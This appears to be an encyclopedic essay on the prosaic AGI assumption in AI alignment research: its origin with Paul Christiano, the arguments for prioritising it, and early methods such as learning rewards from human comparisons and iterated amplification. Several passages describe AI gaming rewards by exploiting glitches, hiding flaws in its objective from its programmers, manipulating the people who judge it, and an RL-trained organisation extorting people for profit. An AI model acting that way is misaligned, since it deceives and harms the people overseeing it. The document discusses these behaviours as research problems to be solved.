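# The prosaic AGI assumption and its place in AI alignment research

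## What "prosaic AGI" means and where the idea came from

Prosaic AGI is artificial general intelligence built from known machine-learning techniques, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. The term comes from Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later worked at OpenAI. In an essay of 19 November 2016, he argued that research on alignment, or making advanced AI act as its makers intend, should start with this case because researchers can already sketch such a system. The prosaic AGI assumption is the working premise that AGI will, or may well, be built this way, so researchers can study alignment using current techniques. Much of today's alignment research relies on some version of this premise, though the versions differ more than their shared name implies.

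### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Some writers prefer the term transformative AI, which means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do. This is separate from skill, since an assistant can try to do what people want and do it badly, or skillfully pursue something else. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay on the history of the word, traces it to the demanding problem of making a system that you can safely delegate to and trust not to act against you.

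A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers so that each layer works on the output of the one before. Deep learning is machine learning that uses networks with many layers. The Slate Star Codex blog essay *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016) gives the standard description of image recognition, in which a low layer resolves the image into edges, a middle layer turns the edges into shapes, and the highest layer turns the shapes into subjects. Training produces these steps without a programmer writing them. It usually starts with random weights, then repeatedly measures how far the network's output is from the desired output and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a procedure called gradient descent.

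Reinforcement learning (RL) suits tasks where people can score a result but can't supply the right answer themselves. The learner acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score.

Pretraining is the first and broadest training stage of most current systems, in which a network learns to predict large amounts of data. A language model is pretrained on text, and it assigns a probability to every possible next word given the words so far. Its error, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word, averaged over the text. For a single word, the loss is 0.69 if the network gave it a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and do tasks, often with RL. In 2016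 this recipe was not yet the leading one, and Christiano expected a prosaic system to reach superhuman performance through RL.

### Alignment research before the essay

The best-known technical programme of 2014 belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Soares and Fallenstein described it that year in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Some of it dealt with how to specify the right goals and limit the damage when the specification is wrong, but much of it concerned what they called highly reliable agent design, the search for a general understanding of how to build reasoning systems that dependably pursue a given set of objectives. Researchers worked on mathematical questions such as what makes a decision rational, or how a reasoner should bet on a theorem that it has not had time to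 prove. They had to assume very little about which techniques AI developers would use, but they did have to accept that a general theory of reasoning would help whoever built such a system.

Meanwhile, deep learning was working. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues list results that had impressed them: networks that wrote accurate captions for images, networks that learned many different Atari games by RL, and a Go program that combined deep networks with search and beat one of the best players in the world. Their list also includes a Bayesian method that learned a visual concept from a single example without using deep networks, so "machine learning" in 2016 did not yet mean one family of techniques. At the end of October that year, three weeks before Christiano's essay, *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The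 Bostromian Paradigm?* asked whether the new results required any changes to the usual way of thinking about AI risk, which dated from the early 2000s and was best known from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

Two agendas had already begun to address this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, stayed closest to existing systems. Its subject was, in words that Taylor and colleagues quote, "the empirical study of practical safety problems in modern machine learning systems". Its problems included how a system should behave when the world differs from its training data, and scalable oversight, which now means methods for judging AI work that is too hard for a person to judge unaided. Amodei and colleagues expected the research to help with both short-term and long-term risks. This made the agenda easy to accept, because it required no assumptions about AGI.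 A reader who thought AGI was centuries away could still want a cleaning robot or a medical classifier to fail gracefully.

Taylor and colleagues implicitly made very nearly the prosaic AGI assumption several months before it was named. They used "AI system" for any artificial intelligence, usually one well beyond the state of the art, and "ML system" for one whose algorithms are "qualitatively similar to modern machine learning techniques". They then asked how to align ML systems much more capable than any in existence.

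The bet shaped their standards. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it worked only because the system had not discovered some fact or thought of some strategy, since a more capable system would discover it. They had in mind guarantees as strong as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", which hardly anyone asks of an ordinary classifier. They wanted such strong guarantees because greater capability can make matters worse. Suppose an RL system trains on a game's score and the game has a glitch that yields enormous scores. A weak learner plays the game because it never finds the glitch, but a strong learner exploits the glitch instead of playing as the programmers intended. They expected such loopholes to be subtler and more plentiful outside games. They also raised the worse possibility that a system able to represent its programmers' beliefs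 would have an incentive to hide any defect in its objective, because the programmers would repair the defect if they knew about it.

Taylor and colleagues' eight research topics follow from worries of this kind. "Informed oversight" is the problem of training a system to take actions that help an overseer assess it. "Mild optimization" is the problem of making a system stop once it has achieved a goal well enough. "Inductive ambiguity identification" is the problem of training a classifier to detect when its training data leave the right answer unclear, and to ask about those cases. They illustrate it with an old parable in which the US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network does remarkably well, but someone then notices that it has only learned to tell bright photos from dark ones, because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the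 American ones under cloud. The classifier they wanted would detect that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask how to label such a case.

By the summer of 2016, MIRI had produced one agenda that did not depend on machine learning and another that did. Christiano co-authored *Concrete Problems*, and Taylor and colleagues credit conversations with him for some of their topics. But nobody had yet singled out the assumption about future AI and defended it.

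### Christiano's definition

Christiano first called his essay "Prosaic AI control", using "control" for what most people now call alignment. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, republished it in November 2018 as "Prosaic AI alignment". The essay defines prosaic AGI as a system that can replicate human behaviour but "doesn't involve qualitatively new ideas about 'how intelligence works'".

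Christiano gave a rough sketch of how such a system might be built. A large neural network might reproduce "fast" human cognition, roughly what a person does without stopping to deliberate. Adding simple computational mechanisms, such as short-term memory, long-term memory and attention, might produce a human-level architecture. RL would then be the most likely way to train it past the human level. He counted an approach as prosaic if a programmer could already write down some code and say that it might work, given enough computing power and a lot of fiddling with the settings. In 2016 he thought superhuman RL met this test but no alignment proposal did, and this gap worried him.

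Christiano also wrote that prosaic AGI, by construction, "doesn't involve unknown unknowns". Its builders would still have to learn which approach succeeds, which network design and optimisation method to use, and how the system behaves in experiments. But these are known unknowns, because a researcher in 2016 could already have written down the questions. Christiano's condition rules out a discovery that changes the questions themselves. If this holds, nobody can justify delay by saying that the nature of AGI is still a mystery.

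Christiano's definition of prosaic AGI covers more than larger versions of existing systems. He counted model architectures among the details still to be settled, and his list of components already included attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, after his essay, but it would be odd to say that it took the field outside the prosaic case. *What is prosaic alignment?*, on AISafety.info, a reference site run by specialists and volunteers, describes the assumption as the view that techniques already in use would produce AGI "if scaled far enough". Read literally, that is narrower than Christiano's definition, because it covers only bigger versions of today's systems.

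The border is still vague, because no one has a measure of when an idea is "qualitatively" new. "Machine learning" doesn't settle it. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay whose subject is the difficulty of technical alignment, expects AGI to come from learning algorithms that use some of the same tricks as the human brain. Its writer calls this a special case of machine learning, and also says that nobody has invented it yet. An AGI of that sort would be machine learning through and through, and on most readings it would not be prosaic. (Google DeepMind met the same problem of borders when it defined its own version of the assumption in 2025, and drew them more broadly.)

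### Possible, likely, or worth assuming

People who say they accept or reject "the prosaic AGI assumption" may mean any of three claims. The weakest is that prosaic AGI is possible, meaning that known techniques could produce AGI with enough computation and engineering. A stronger claim is that the first AGI will probably be prosaic. The strongest is a recommendation that alignment researchers proceed as if prosaic AGI were coming. The claims are ranked here only by how much each commits a person to. They are logically distinct, and people do hold one without another.

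Someone can grant that scaled-up versions of present techniques might reach AGI and still bet that an algorithm nobody has invented yet will get there first. *Foom & Doom 2* takes this position, which accepts only the weakest form of the prosaic AGI assumption. Evidence that language models keep improving should count somewhat against that bet, but it doesn't refute it, because a technique can improve for years and still not be the first to reach AGI.

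Christiano himself made the recommendation without making the prediction. In 2016 he said there was a reasonable chance, which he put at more than 10 per cent, that people would build prosaic AGI. His argument in the essay doesn't require it to be more likely than not. In *My recent posts*, a roundup of his writing, his one-line summary is that research "should first consider the case where AI involves no 'unknown unknowns'". He was proposing an order of work, which could be right even if prosaic AGI is never built.

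The opposite combination is to expect prosaic AGI but see little hope of aligning it. *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?* says that a fundamentally different approach is less likely to succeed first, and calls this unfortunate. The post's understanding is that most MIRI-style alignment work has no bearing on prosaic AGI, and that MIRI considers the proposals that do bear on it almost certainly impossible. It asks whether MIRI is right. A reader who believed so might reasonably work on delaying prosaic AGI instead of aligning it.

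People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. An impressive new model is evidence that prosaic AGI is likely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone can align such a system, and the recommendation depends on that as well.

### How the word changed

Christiano used "prosaic" to describe how a future AGI would be built, and the word set no limit on the system's capability; his essay talks about prosaic superhuman AGI. Five years later, some researchers still used the word for systems far more capable than chatbots. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, by MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2021), drew a long reply from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. They argued about whether training could produce an AI able to carry out a "pivotal act", meaning a feat large enough to change humanity's prospects, without also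 making it deceptive. Yudkowsky's example was designing a working nanotechnological system. Hubinger accepted the example because an advanced AI that couldn't do that probably couldn't do anything else pivotal.

But people were already using "prosaic" to describe alignment methods as well as AGI itself. In the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, another forum debate of the period, people argue about how powerful "prosaic alignment techniques" are. One commenter tried to convey Yudkowsky's view by comparing him to someone worried about ageing, surrounded by people who say they agree and then propose to cure cancer with "prosaic radiotherapy techniques". In this comparison, radiotherapy is real medicine for the wrong disease, and "prosaic" suggests work that is workmanlike but beside the point. Another commenter replied with the fair point that the people who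 work on ageing seem to use quite prosaic techniques too.

The term's meaning shifted for an innocent reason, which AISafety.info more or less explains. If present techniques would be enough for AGI, researchers can try alignment proposals on present systems, so the research tends to be concrete and empirical. When people keep the experiments but drop the assumption about AGI, "prosaic alignment" comes to mean any alignment work on current models. The most common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.

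By then the two senses could contradict each other. In one forum exchange, a commenter remarked that if superintelligence never happens, prosaic alignment is the only kind there is. Someone else pointed out that Christiano's whole programme was about aligning superintelligence, and that "prosaic" had never meant "dumb". *Real AGI*, which proposes to define AGI by a list of cognitive abilities, uses the newer sense when it says that a similar picture of advanced AI appears in most work on aligning superintelligence, "but not in prosaic alignment work". That contrast works only with the newer meaning, because a superintelligence can be prosaic under the 2016 definition. A researcher who teaches a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is doing prosaic alignment in the newer sense, and may have no opinion about where AGI will come from.

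## The argument for working on prosaic AGI first

Christiano concluded in his 2016 essay that prosaic AGI "should probably be the largest focus of current research on alignment". He thought prosaic AGI had a reasonable chance of arriving, that nobody knew how to align it, and that building it was unlikely to teach anyone how. Researchers could start on the problem immediately, and he expected much of their work to be useful even if AGI took another form. He also thought alignment work matters about ten times more if powerful AI comes soon, which is when it is most likely to be prosaic.

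### A chance above one in ten

Christiano put the probability of prosaic AGI above 10 per cent mainly because he knew of no convincing argument against it. He also cited the previous thirty years, in which learning algorithms with plenty of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with methods that required programmers to understand how to think.

Christiano also imagined forcing a researcher in 1990 to write down a concrete way that an AGI might work. He thought the researcher could easily have given a probability of 10 to 20 per cent to the cluster of designs that Christiano called prosaic in 2016, and 20 to 40 per cent if asked what an AGI without new ideas would look like. If so, a guess about the design of AGI can stay roughly right for decades. But nobody ran this survey, and it is hard to judge how much confidence neural networks deserved in 1990 when we know how well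 they later did.

Still, this step requires only a 10 per cent chance that AGI will come from known ideas. Anyone who rejects it has to be at least 90 per cent confident that AGI won't, which is a lot of confidence about a technology that doesn't exist. But a 10 per cent chance isn't enough to make prosaic AGI the field's largest focus, so the argument depends mostly on the other steps.

### The profit-maximising organisation

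Christiano expected a prosaic superhuman system to use RL because other methods would need new ideas to get past the human level. RL needs a reward that a computer can calculate. He found it easy to imagine such a system playing games with superhuman skill, but no one had a ready-to-implement method for training it to pursue human values.

His example was a decentralised autonomous organisation, a kind of company that runs on software, which developers train by RL to maximise its profit. With powerful enough RL, it might outcompete human organisations at making and selling widgets, and also at influencing government policy or extorting and manipulating people, since those can be profitable too. The shareholders might benefit as long as they kept effective control of the hardware and the reward signal. Existing laws could govern the organisation while it was weak. They would not be enough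 if it were much more powerful than its owners and the police, and nobody had a way to make it represent even the shareholders' interests, let alone anyone else's.

Developers could respond by agreeing to handicap their systems or not to let them act alone. Christiano worried that anyone who didn't fully comply would gain an economic advantage, and that a few defectors with very powerful systems might quickly overtake the honest majority. He compared the situation to nuclear weapons. He thought humanity would probably cope but saw a significant risk that it wouldn't, especially if AI progress was fast or international politics was tense. So this part of the argument doesn't depend on catastrophe being the default outcome.

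A commenter later objected to the way Christiano described RL. The commenter argued that reward is a signal that reshapes the system's thinking during training, not necessarily something the system wants, so a wise choice of rewards might produce a mind that does what people wish. Christiano agreed that RL needn't produce a system that is trying to get reward, only one that does get a lot of it in situations like those in training. But he didn't think anybody knew how to choose rewards that would have the desired effect, so the problem remains under either description of RL.

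### What building the system would teach

Christiano doubted that waiting for a real AGI system to study would give alignment researchers the ideas they lacked. He granted that they would learn which approach to AGI works, fill in many details of design and training, and get some experimental data, which he thought might make them several times more efficient. But the alignment proposals of 2016 weren't held up by a lack of such details, and nobody could even say which experiments to run first.

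Much of this argument rests on the claim that prosaic AGI involves no "unknown unknowns", which is a stipulation and guarantees less than the argument needs. It excludes surprises about how intelligence works, but a system built on no new principle could still behave in unexpected ways or acquire unexpected goals, and its training could open up new ways to align it. Whether such surprises would transform the alignment problem is an empirical question, and Christiano's answer was a forecast. Defining "prosaic" to exclude more kinds of surprise strengthens the case for starting early, but it also makes the AGI people actually build less likely to qualify.

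The forecast now looks doubtful in at least one respect. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on how much good people can do in different AI futures, suggests that the current paradigm might be unusually safe because today's models learn a great deal about human values from pretraining on human text, which makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. The note contrasts these models with systems that learn from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. Those systems are much closer to what Christiano had in mind in 2016. If this is right, ordinary progress in machine learning changed the alignment problem considerably without anyone discovering how intelligence works.

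Christiano had leaned the other way in August 2019, in *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He thought prosaic AI was about as bad for alignment as things could have turned out, because it encourages people to proceed by trial and error. The two views are partly compatible, since pretraining may give a model a good grasp of human values even if trial and error is a poor way to check that it acts on them. Waiting would still have been risky, because nobody in 2016 could count on the surprise being pleasant.

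### Starting before the details are known

Christiano thought that prosaic alignment was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be if prosaic AGI already existed. Existing proposals depended only weakly on details such as the network's architecture or the optimisation method. An approach that worked for even one combination of those details would be a big accomplishment, and researchers could then ask how much it depended on that combination.

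He also put an upper limit on how much uncertainty about the architecture of AGI could slow alignment work. In the extreme case, each possible architecture needs a completely different approach to alignment, and work on the wrong one is worthless. A researcher who doesn't know which architecture AGI will use should then work on the most likely one. If its probability is *p*, the work has a chance *p* of being useful, so its expected value is *p* times what it would be if the researcher knew the answer. Knowing in advance therefore speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/*p*. For the imagined researcher of 1990, who gave the right cluster a probability of 20 to 40 per cent, that factor would have been between 2.5 and 5. In less extreme cases, where some of the work is useful whichever architecture is used, uncertainty slows the work less.

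One reader thought Christiano had this backwards, and that the bound should use the *least* likely possibility. The reader imagined a field that divides its effort among the possibilities in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose there are four possibilities, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the last turns out to be right. Only a tenth of the field's effort went to it, so knowing in advance would have made the field ten times as productive.

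Christiano replied that he was thinking of the first marginal unit of effort, which goes to the most likely possibility and has its expected impact discounted only by the probability that this possibility is right. He accepted that someone who guesses wrong might achieve far less than if they had known which possibility was right. The reader was satisfied but added that a group of researchers would still want to cover several of the more likely possibilities.

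Christiano's figure is the average value of adding one researcher to a nearly empty field, taken over the ways the world might turn out, while the reader's is the worst outcome for a field that has divided its work among several approaches. Christiano's is more useful for someone in 2016 deciding whether to start on prosaic alignment, but it can make the work seem less risky than it is, since at *p* = 0.4, in the extreme case, there is a 60 per cent chance that the work is worth nothing.

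The bound is also reassuring only if *p* is fairly large. If *p* is 0.02, the bound allows a fiftyfold loss. Christiano expected *p* to be larger because the details most likely to be critical were large-scale decisions about architecture, for which there are relatively few options. The bound also depends on someone having already thought of the design, because nobody can work on it otherwise. Prosaic AGI meets this condition by definition, but outside the prosaic case the bound offers little reassurance.

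Christiano described what an early start would involve in *A possible stance for AI control research*, an essay on the website Arbital. He wanted researchers to get their methods working on existing systems. Once they had solved an easy version of the problem, they would move to weaker or more pessimistic assumptions, making the problem harder and the solutions more widely applicable.

In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, he worried that AI might become especially good at pursuing simple objectives that are poor stand-ins for what people really want. He saw no such gap in the systems of the time, which made the problem difficult to study. He still thought empirical work was possible if researchers restricted themselves to "scalable" methods, which keep working, and preferably work better, as AI becomes more capable. That standard is sensible but hard to test early. An experiment on a weak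 system can show that a method fails, but not that it will still work on a system far stronger than any that exists, so researchers have to add an argument about why it should.

### If AGI takes another form

Christiano thought aligning prosaic AGI would very likely have important similarities with aligning whatever AGI people actually build, because any AGI will probably use many of the same techniques. If those techniques cause problems for alignment, researchers will have to deal with them sooner or later. He also thought that a concrete model is one of the best aids to progress, even for someone who is sure that at least one qualitative change is coming.

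This short argument makes it plausible that future systems will share some problems with prosaic ones. It gives little evidence about how many of the *solutions* would still work, which is what a researcher choosing a project would most like to know. In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides with the same title as the Arbital essay, Christiano (2017) described the task as producing an aligned counterpart of an existing AI that is nearly as efficient as the original. He noted that this is a "different problem for each possible AI".

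In the 2019 interview, AI Impacts asked him what he would think of his approach if he learned that AGI would not be prosaic. He answered that "maybe that solution is totally useless," or maybe it would share subproblems with the solution people needed. He leaned towards the second possibility. For example, he thought that aligning expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules, would involve much of the same reasoning as aligning systems that learn. He also expected learning to play a part in powerful AI even if other techniques did too. But he doubted that the eventual alignment algorithm would look much like the one he was then working on.

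Christiano argued for an overlap in techniques but mostly asserted an overlap in solutions. This matters because the argument depends most on overlap when prosaic AGI is unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that prosaic AGI has a probability of 0.1 and that work on it keeps 30 per cent of its value in every other case. The expected value of the work, as a share of what it would be if prosaic AGI were certain, is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the overlap. Someone who accepts only Christiano's minimum of 10 per cent is therefore relying mainly on the overlap, whose size Christiano never estimated.

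Similar expectations about overlap still appear in debates over AI timelines. In the discussion of *broad timelines*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer fairly well if AI takes longer, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well if AI arrives sooner. That may be true, but it is one person's expectation, and AI that takes longer to arrive won't necessarily be a different kind of AI.

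### If prosaic AGI cannot be aligned

In 2016, some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano's first reply was that such claims are very hard to get right because they require ruling out every possible solution, much as claiming that a computer system is secure requires ruling out every possible attack. He thought the arguments for infeasibility were nowhere near rigorous enough to do that.

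His other reply was that an attempt to align prosaic AGI could be valuable even if it failed, because it might prove the task infeasible. Such a proof would mean that nobody could quickly catch up on alignment after building prosaic AGI, so preventing a catastrophe would depend on coordination. He thought AI researchers would probably also need strong evidence of infeasibility before they moved seriously towards another way of building AI or started talking about the coordination required.

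The value of a failed attempt to align prosaic AGI depends on what the failure shows, as Christiano explained to AI Impacts. Researchers might find that no perfectly scalable method exists, meaning one that turns any AI, however sophisticated, into an equally sophisticated aligned one. He didn't think that would necessarily be damning, because there might still be a method that almost always works. It would be much worse to learn that anything resembling an extrapolation of existing techniques would definitely kill everyone. Even then, he had some hope that people would choose not to build such an AI, if the evidence could convince a reasonably broad group. If the evidence was no better than what MIRI could already offer, he would become almost as pessimistic as MIRI.

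The two replies are in some tension. If infeasibility is so hard to prove, researchers who fail will probably have a list of methods that didn't work rather than a proof. Christiano told AI Impacts that a few failed attempts are little evidence that a problem is really hard, but he expected that trying the obvious approach would teach people something about why it failed. A failure that researchers understand well could change minds without a proof, but if they don't understand it, they may keep disagreeing about whether to try again.

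### Why early AGI counts for more

Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as it does if AI arrives later. He reasoned that work on a problem has diminishing returns, and a problem with a distant deadline will receive more work in total, so an extra hour adds less. He also thought that early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic, presumably because there would be less time to come up with something new.

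Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, had already modelled this kind of reasoning. He assumed that when people have very little idea how difficult a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources they spend on it. Going from one researcher to two then helps as much as going from a hundred to two hundred. The value of one more unit of work is therefore proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline. If safety work for late AI will total ten times as much as safety work for early AI, an extra unit of work for late AI is worth a tenth as much as an extra unit for early AI.

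Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates, counting AI within 20 years as early and AI 20 to 70 years away as late. By the median estimates, early AI was only 0.22 times as likely as late AI. But work on late AI would get 10 times the resources, and researchers' view of what would help was 1.5 times as clear for early AI as for late AI. Multiplying the three factors gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI. The factor of 10 was the median of five guesses, which ranged from 1.4 to 30.

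His second model assumed that work done today attracts more work later, which favours the late scenarios because they leave more time for growth. The medians then gave 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which put late AI ahead. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. Without the probabilities, early AI gets a weight of 15 in the first model and 3 in the second. Christiano's 10 falls within that range, but the range is based on a handful of guesses.

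An example with invented inputs shows the effect of giving early cases more weight. Suppose AGI comes within 15 years with probability 0.2 and later with probability 0.8, and that half of the early cases and a tenth of the later ones are prosaic. The probability of prosaic AGI is then 0.10 + 0.08, or 18 per cent. If each early case counts ten times, the prosaic cases add up to 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08 and all cases add up to 2.00 + 0.80 = 2.80, so the prosaic share rises to about 39 per cent. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at these values.

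| Change to the example | Probability of prosaic AGI | Prosaic share after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 39% |
| Early cases count 3 times instead of 10 | 18% | 27% |
| Probability of early AGI is 0.05 | 12% | 24% |
| Probability of early AGI is 0.5 | 30% | 46% |
| Four fifths of early cases are prosaic | 24% | 60% |
| One fifth of early cases are prosaic | 12% | 17% |
| One tenth of early cases are prosaic, as in later cases | 10% | 10% |

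The result depends most on how many of the early cases are prosaic. If half of them are, no weight on early cases can raise the prosaic share above one half. If prosaic AGI is equally common among early and late cases, the weight makes no difference. This part of Christiano's argument therefore gives very little reason to prioritize prosaic AGI to someone who expects AGI soon but thinks it will come from a new kind of algorithm.

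The extra weight for early cases is disputed. In a 2026 note, Forethought compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It agrees that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but a longer wait gives people concerned about the problem time to gather money, train colleagues and understand the situation better. Forethought also estimates that, if humanity avoids a takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Aiming at 2027 therefore makes sense only for people who can reduce the risk by correspondingly more in that scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition, while funders should look closer to 2035 because large sums take time to spend well. This supports some extra weight for early cases in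 technical research, but the note does not imply a factor of ten.

With the example's numbers, the argument supports giving prosaic AGI a large share of alignment research. It supports making prosaic AGI the "largest focus" if the other 61 per cent is split among many designs that each need their own research. Prosaic AGI, at 39 per cent, is then easily the biggest single target, and the only one that researchers can already describe in any detail. But MIRI's agent foundations research aimed at a general theory that would help with AGI of any design. If such a theory is within reach, it would help in the whole 61 per cent and in some of the prosaic cases, so it could rival prosaic AGI as the largest focus. Christiano's stronger conclusion therefore depends on his claim that prosaic alignment is unusually easy to start on, as well as on the probabilities.

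The argument also weakens as people act on it. The tenfold weight comes from neglect, and each researcher who moves to prosaic alignment makes the next one slightly less useful there. Cotton-Barratt thought the right response might be a portfolio of separate efforts aimed at different scenarios. When few people worked on prosaic AGI, following either his advice or Christiano's meant putting more people on it.

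## Alignment methods designed for prosaic AGI, 2016 to 2018

In 2016, Christiano complained that nobody could write down an alignment method in code and say that it might work. Between June 2017 and November 2018, he and other researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published four designs that came closer to this standard: learning a reward from human comparisons, iterated amplification, debate, and recursive reward modelling. Learning from comparisons is now a standard part of training language models. The other three designs were meant for tasks that people can't judge unaided, which makes them more important for AGI, but there was much less early evidence for them.

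### What a method had to do

Designers of alignment methods for prosaic AGI expect a powerful learner but don't know its architecture. They therefore have to treat the learner as a trainable black box. They can control what it trains on and respond to what it does, but their methods can't depend on how the network works inside. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) stressed in *AI safety via debate* that their method places no restriction on the structure of the participating networks.

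The method also has to keep working as the learner improves. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues regarded any solution that doesn't scale with the agents as a stopgap. Hand-written rewards usually don't scale this way because of the loopholes that worried Taylor and colleagues.

Finally, aligned agents have to be competitive. Leike and colleagues wanted them to match other agents in cost and performance, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones. In early 2017, Christiano had set a stricter standard, under which the share of resources devoted to alignment falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that he cared about competitiveness much more than Yudkowsky did. He was terrified of an algorithm whose outputs are valuable but also likely to lead to catastrophe, both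 for reasons nobody understands. Anyone who refused to use it would face the economic disadvantage he had warned about in 2016. The early papers therefore discuss in detail how many labels and how much computation each method needs.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents using human comparisons of their behaviour instead of a hand-written reward. This lets people teach behaviour they can recognise but couldn't program, such as a robot doing a backflip. The agent acts in a game or simulated world and learns by ordinary RL, except that its reward comes from a second network, called the reward model. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, calls it a tie, or declines to compare them. The reward model trains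 on all the comparisons collected so far, and the agent keeps adapting to the updated reward.

The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers add up to *R*₁ for the first clip and *R*₂ for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

P(1 over 2) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

and training adjusts the reward model to minimise

loss = −Σ [*μ*₁ log P(1 over 2) + *μ*₂ log P(2 over 1)]

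where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the person chose the first clip, *μ*₁ is 1 and *μ*₂ is 0. If they chose the second, the values are reversed, and a tie makes both one half. Suppose the totals are 2 and 1. The model then predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person prefers the first clip. The comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if they do and 1.31 if they don't. Chess ratings work in much the same way, because the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The researchers also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

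A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the researchers' time. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match RL with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent did better than ordinary RL on the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so small differences mean little. The low cost is more persuasive. Training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and, at the US minimum wage, about $36 in labour.

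When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless volleys. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with expert demonstrations and reached superhuman scores on two of nine games without using the game's score as a reward. But when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it, the agent's predicted score rose while its real score fell sharply. New comparisons can correct this kind of error if people notice it.

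That condition is easy to meet in Atari but might not be for AGI. The people in these experiments could see what was happening in a two-second clip, and a bad agent did no harm outside the simulation. Christiano told Filan that he was interested in the method partly because it makes clear its main assumption, that a person can tell which of two behaviours is better. His example was an AI that writes emails for its user. After sending a hundred billion emails, the AI may predict far better than the user which one will get a good response. The user can judge more accurately after seeing the reply, or how the friendship looks three years later, but a longer wait also gives the AI more opportunity to manipulate what the user judges by.

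The agent is the part of this design that relies on the prosaic AGI assumption, because it has to be a learner that RL can train on whatever number the reward model produces. People could use the comparisons and the reward model to score any system whose behaviour they can watch and understand.

Developers later applied the same method to language models, using written answers instead of video clips, and reinforcement learning from human feedback became a standard stage of training. They have since added other signals, such as judgements by AI models and automatic checks on whether code works. The method has therefore proved affordable, and it is used in systems far more capable than an Atari agent. However, its success on answers that people can judge is weak evidence that it will work on answers they can't.

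### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification, is meant for tasks that a person cannot perform or judge alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a human expert and an untrained model. The expert breaks a question into easier subquestions, the model answers those, and the expert combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, without help. As the model improves, the expert can use it to answer harder questions. A second network learns from examples to break down questions and combine answers as the expert does, which saves most of the expert's time.

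One of their test problems is to find where a number ends up after a rule is applied repeatedly. For example, if the rule sends 1 to 4, 4 to 6, 6 to 2, and 2 to 7, then 1 ends up at 7 after four steps. The expert can look up any single step and knows that a long sequence of steps can be split into two halves.

In the first round, the model's answers are random, so it can't help with either half of the four-step question. But the expert can answer two-step questions alone by looking up two single steps, such as 1 to 4 and 4 to 6. The model trains on many such answers until it can do two steps at once.

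In the second round, the expert asks the model where 1 ends up after two steps, and the model answers 6. The expert then asks where 6 ends up after two steps, and the model answers 7. The expert gives 7 as the answer to the original question, and the model trains on this and similar answers until it can do four steps at once. Each further round doubles the distance, so five rounds are enough for the longest questions in the experiment, which have 63 steps. (In the real training process the rounds overlap, because everything runs at the same time.)

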